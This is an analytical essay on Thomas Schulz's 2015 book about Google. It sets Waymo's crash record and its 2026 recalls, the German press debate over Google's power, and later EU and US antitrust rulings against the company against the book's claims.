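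Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes its estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of who was at fault.

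This is a company's analysis of its own product, but independent researchers found something similar. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the reduction at 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, which is probably the closest of the three to the busy city traffic Schulz had in mind.

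Deaths are too rare to support firm conclusions yet. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so they would average only about three over the total distance Waymo has driven.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

In mid-November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle authority said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The authority called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets.

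On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with the federal safety regulator, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already corrected the software. The other was for cars that drove in closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*) reports 11 cases of cars entering closed lanes and no final remedy. Waymo had already recalled more than 3,800 cars in June over closed construction zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*), so the earlier measures evidently weren't enough.

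Eleven entries are few compared with millions of rides, and the overall crash figures matter more to a passenger. But all the cars run essentially the same software, so they can all make the same mistake until the engineers correct it. Police hand signals were also still causing trouble 12 years after reporters had named them as a weakness.

### Judging a laboratory by its announcements

Judged by its announced projects, Google X looked mostly like a failure in early 2021. Loon and Makani had been shut down, and the self-driving car was carrying passengers in a few suburbs. By late 2026, the car alone had made the laboratory's record look far better. Colin Gillis, a financial analyst, had said in the *Mercury News* article that Google needed only one or two hits for the strategy to pay off.

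Waymo may be that hit, but giving many rides doesn't make it profitable. If the average fare were $20, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year, less than a tenth of the $5.6 billion Waymo raised from investors in 2024 alone.

X labels projects that have left the laboratory "graduated", which doesn't help much in telling successes from failures. Its list includes both Waymo and a business version of the Google Glass spectacles, which Google stopped selling in 2023. Loon also left X to become its own company in 2018, and later closed.

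Google Brain, the neural network project that Brin had ignored, was perhaps the most valuable thing to come out of Google X in its early years. It moved to Google in 2012, and Teller told the *New York Times* in February 2015 that it was already producing value comparable to the total cost of Google X. It looked nothing like a moonshot to a visitor, since it improved products that people already used and had no balloon or prototype car to show.

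## How does the book judge Google's power, and what did German reviewers think?

There is little direct evidence of how Schulz judges Google's power at the end of the book. A Goodreads reader found it well researched in 2020 but complained that Schulz's liking for the company showed in the closing pages. The publisher describes it as an urgently needed contribution to an often emotional debate about data and the digital future. One reader's impression and an advertisement are only weak evidence of a fairly sympathetic ending, and neither shows whether Schulz wanted new rules for Google.

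Schulz's magazine articles could be harsher than the book. *Die deutsche Presse und Google*, a 2020 study of German press coverage by Löblich and Nietzke, quotes his *Spiegel* cover story of March 2014, in which he wrote that the "future machine" wanted to determine and steer the world of tomorrow, and that Google made its decisions alone, even if half of humanity didn't want them. The publisher later used "future machine" in its descriptions of the book, so that phrase comes from Schulz. The menacing line about steering the world of tomorrow, in the text for foreign publishers, probably does too. In August 2015, two months before the book came out, he wrote about the founders' vision "but also the arrogance".

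### The argument of the March 2015 essay

In *Tomorrowland*, Schulz makes a fuller argument, but it is about Silicon Valley as a whole and can't be taken as the book's verdict on Google. He argues that digital technology is changing society as deeply as industrialisation did in the nineteenth century, only much faster, and that "just a few hundred people" are driving the change. They regard regulation as an anachronism. Their companies operate everywhere, while politicians are slow and can only make laws for their own countries. Schulz concludes that society has to debate the rules politically instead of leaving the future to engineers.

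The comparison with industrialisation was hard to support in 2015. Schulz points to the iPhone, driverless cars and the algorithms that handled some 70 per cent of American stock trading. But output per hour in American businesses had been growing at only about half the pace of the decade before. New technology can take decades to show up in such figures, as steam power did, so they don't refute him, though they do weaken his claim that the change is "much faster".

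Schulz gives no source for his figure of a few hundred people, and he also mentions an "innumerable army" of programmers and engineers behind them. The figure is plausible if it refers to those who decide what the big companies try to build. Those people have less control over what succeeds. For example, Page and Brin could have internet balloons launched but couldn't make them profitable.

Schulz's own interviews complicate his claim that money is not these people's main concern. Peter Thiel advises founders to find a market they can dominate and keep their monopoly as long as possible. Sebastian Thrun expects the optimists who change the world to gather more wealth and power along the way. Schulz concedes that Airbnb's talk of a fairer economy may be "fancy window dressing", yet he is certain that its co-founder Joe Gebbia means it. Gebbia's sincerity matters little here, because a company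 that dominates a market leaves its customers with little choice, whatever its founder's motives.

Schulz has good evidence of the contempt for regulation, but most of it again comes from Uber. The company ignored court orders in Germany and launched in Portland, Oregon, despite a city ban. Thrun told Schulz that rules exist to cement existing structures and added, "We are trying to circumvent them." He thought Uber would have had no chance if it had moved more slowly, given all the laws it was breaking. Airbnb was more cooperative, running a joint project with Portland and adding lodging tax to its bills in San Francisco.

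Google behaved differently again. According to Löblich and Nietzke, it opened a lobbying office in Berlin in 2008 and bought full-page newspaper advertisements against a German bill in 2012. Between 2012 and 2018 it also supplied, on average, almost 75 per cent of the funding of a Berlin institute for internet research. Google seems to have wanted a say in national laws rather than considering them obsolete, since it spent so much on the people who write and study them. This is perhaps more awkward for Schulz's proposal than contempt for the laws would be, because it gives the company a place in the debate he calls for.

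National law also proved stronger than Thrun suggested. Two weeks after the essay appeared in English, a Frankfurt court banned Uber from offering rides with unlicensed drivers anywhere in Germany. Uber later operated there with licensed drivers.

Schulz writes that nobody will ultimately be able to avoid the transformation, which leaves it unclear what a political debate could still decide. The most sensible reading is that the technology will come anyway but laws can set the terms. The essay ends by calling on politicians, whom he describes as often overstrained and reactionary, to set clear guidelines. He doesn't name any such law, and a reader who accepted his whole argument still wouldn't know whether Schulz wanted to break Google up, restrict its use of data or leave it alone.

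### Reviews and readers

Signed reviews of the book are scarce, and none has been found from a national newspaper, a broadcaster or a trade journal. An encyclopedia summary quotes two short verdicts, one calling the book interesting but somewhat uncritical and the other praising its readable portraits. The summary doesn't name the reviewers or their outlets, and neither quotation has been traced, so they may come from a large newspaper or from a bookshop's website. They aren't enough to show what German critics in general thought.

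Ordinary readers mostly liked Schulz's book. On Goodreads, 197 of the 251 people who rated it gave it four or five stars, and nobody gave it one. These readers chose to read 300 pages about Google, so they may have been friendlier to the company than most Germans. Even admirers noticed how favourable the book was to Google. One joked in November 2015 that somebody would dig it up in 2,000 years, like the Qumran scrolls, as the testimony of a religion, and then called it excellent. Another wrote in 2019 that some people might call it advertising for Google, but that it helped to reduce a "hysterical and hypocritical" dislike of the company.

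The complaint that Schulz is uncritical deserves serious consideration. A correspondent who hopes to be invited back may go easy on a company without noticing. If he describes each project by its purpose, he also tends to adopt the company's own description, which makes the balloons, for example, sound like charity.

In Schulz's defence, readers can't judge a company without knowing its aims. German readers in 2015 had seen plenty of warnings about Google but much less about what its managers thought they were doing. Google's heavy spending on cars and ageing research was hard to explain if it cared only about next year's advertising revenue.

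This defence justifies interviewing people, but not failing to check what they said. Schulz could have reported Google's aims in full and still asked whether its car drove as well as he wrote. If the essay is a fair guide to the book, the complaint is right about technology, where he repeats large claims with little checking. The complaint is weaker on politics, since the essay opens by saying that Uber's founder "can be an asshole", and Schulz points out that everyone Silicon Valley connects to the internet is also a potential customer.

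### The German debate of 2014 and 2015

A sympathetic book about Google was unusual in Germany. Löblich and Nietzke analysed 57 prominent articles published between 2001 and 2018 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Die Welt* and *Der Spiegel*. Despite their different politics, all four presented Google as an almost unlimited and harmful power that politicians had to restrain. They mostly passed over its benefits, such as the many readers it sends to newspaper websites, or described them as a form of dependence. The sample probably exaggerates the hostility, because the researchers found many of the articles by searching for coverage of known controversies, such as Google's street photographs. But they found the same pattern in articles about the company's anniversaries.

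The publishers had money at stake because Google and Facebook were taking most of the spending on online advertising. They had lobbied for a law, in force since August 2013, that let them charge search engines for showing excerpts from their articles. In April 2014 Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, wrote in an open letter to Eric Schmidt in the FAZ, "We are afraid of Google." Lilienthal (2016) quotes the passage in *Fragile Verträglichkeit* and calls it brave. A few months later, in the Deutsche Welle interview *Google power* (Knigge, 2014), Döpfner said he used Google all the time but didn't consider it a normal company.

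The economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, shared the worry. *Marktdominanz von Google, Amazon und Co* (2014), a debate in an economics journal, begins with his view that "information capitalism" was putting the market economy itself in question. A few writers disagreed. In April 2014 the FAZ's own Sunday edition ran an article with a headline to the effect that Google was much better than its reputation. The blogger Weiß (2014), in *Wenn die FAZ über Google auf Englisch*, recommended Benjamin Bratton's reply to an essay on Google that the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff had published in the FAZ. Bratton called the essay "just bad in multiple dimensions at once".

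Some publishers were friendlier to Google in business than in print. In April 2015 Google announced a programme for European journalism with a €150 million fund. The FAZ was a founding member, and *Der Spiegel* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* joined soon afterwards. According to the fund's 2018 report, German projects had received €14.9 million, more than those of any other country. *Der Spiegel*, Schulz's employer, became Google's partner a few months before his book appeared. Nothing suggests that the partnership influenced him, but it is one more reason not to treat the magazine simply as Google's opponent.

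Lilienthal, a professor of journalism in Hamburg, told a media conference in March 2016 that Google was reacting to years of scrutiny by European regulators. He noted that it courted Europeans this way, not Americans or Africans. Springer opposed the programme from the start, but in February 2016 it gave an award to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In his letter two years earlier, Döpfner had called a remark about privacy that he attributed to Zuckerberg even more disturbing than Google's attitude. He explained the change by saying Facebook had found ways to treat publishers fairly, which suggests that the quarrel with Google was at least partly about business.

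### Two rival books

Christoph Keese, a senior manager at Springer, published *Silicon Valley* in 2014, a year before Schulz's book. He had spent about half a year in Palo Alto and had campaigned for the publishers' law. He mainly asked why Europe hadn't invented Google, Facebook or Apple, and looked for the answer in Silicon Valley's unusual culture. Keese disclosed his employer's disputes with Google, so readers could allow for them. Schulz had no such dispute to disclose. If he had a bias, it was in Google's favour and came from his access to the company, which is harder for readers to notice.

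Fricke and Novak (2015) made the case against Google in *The Google File* (*Die Akte Google*). Their publisher advertised it in March 2015 as a "black book" and promised to show how Google turned its users into the product, took over other companies, destroyed jobs and even influenced elections. The advertisement put Google's traffic at more than 4,500 searches a second, but Google's own figure at the time, about 100 billion a month, comes to nearly 40,000 a second. The book may well be more accurate than its blurb. Its subject was the data business that paid for everything else at Google. Schulz expressly set that business aside in his essay, writing that the great change was not about "what Google is doing with our data".

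### What courts and regulators have found since

When Schulz's book came out, the European Commission had been investigating Google for almost five years without a decision. In June 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results while its ranking rules pushed competing services far down the list. The European Court of Justice confirmed the fine in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began.

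The Commission fined Google a second time in 2018, for €4.34 billion, because it required phone makers who wanted its Android app store to install its search app and browser too. A lower EU court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and Google appealed again. The Commission lost a third case in 2024, when the same court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over search advertisements on other companies' websites. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own marketplace for online advertising space.

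American judges reached similar conclusions. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches and had paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion in 2021 alone to make it their default search engine. Most people never change the default, so competitors gained too few users to improve their results.

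In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, found that Google had a second illegal monopoly, in advertising technology. Google ran both the leading software websites use to offer advertising space and the leading exchange where they sell it, and it tied the two together. Brinkema rejected the government's claim about the tools advertisers use to buy space.

The remedies have been milder than the findings. The American government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google can still pay to be the default search engine, though in December 2025 Mehta limited such contracts to one year. Both sides had appealed by early February 2026. In the advertising case, the government asked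 Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, and she heard closing arguments in November 2025. Later rulings may have changed either case by late 2026.

Springer also won part of its fight in November 2025, when a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million in damages to Idealo, a price-comparison site that Springer majority-owns. Google said it would appeal.

The German critics of 2014 were therefore right that Google dominated search and abused its position. But the judges objected to particular contracts and ranking rules, not to Google's wish to shape the future, which had alarmed many commentators. They also did not need new laws. Mehta and Brinkema both applied the Sherman Act of 1890, which the American government had used in 1911 to break up John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Rockefeller is one of the oil barons with whom Schulz compares the new elite. Thrun's complaint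 that lawmakers are slow holds up better. The three EU fines still standing at the end of 2025 came to about €9.5 billion, roughly a tenth of Alphabet's profit for 2024.
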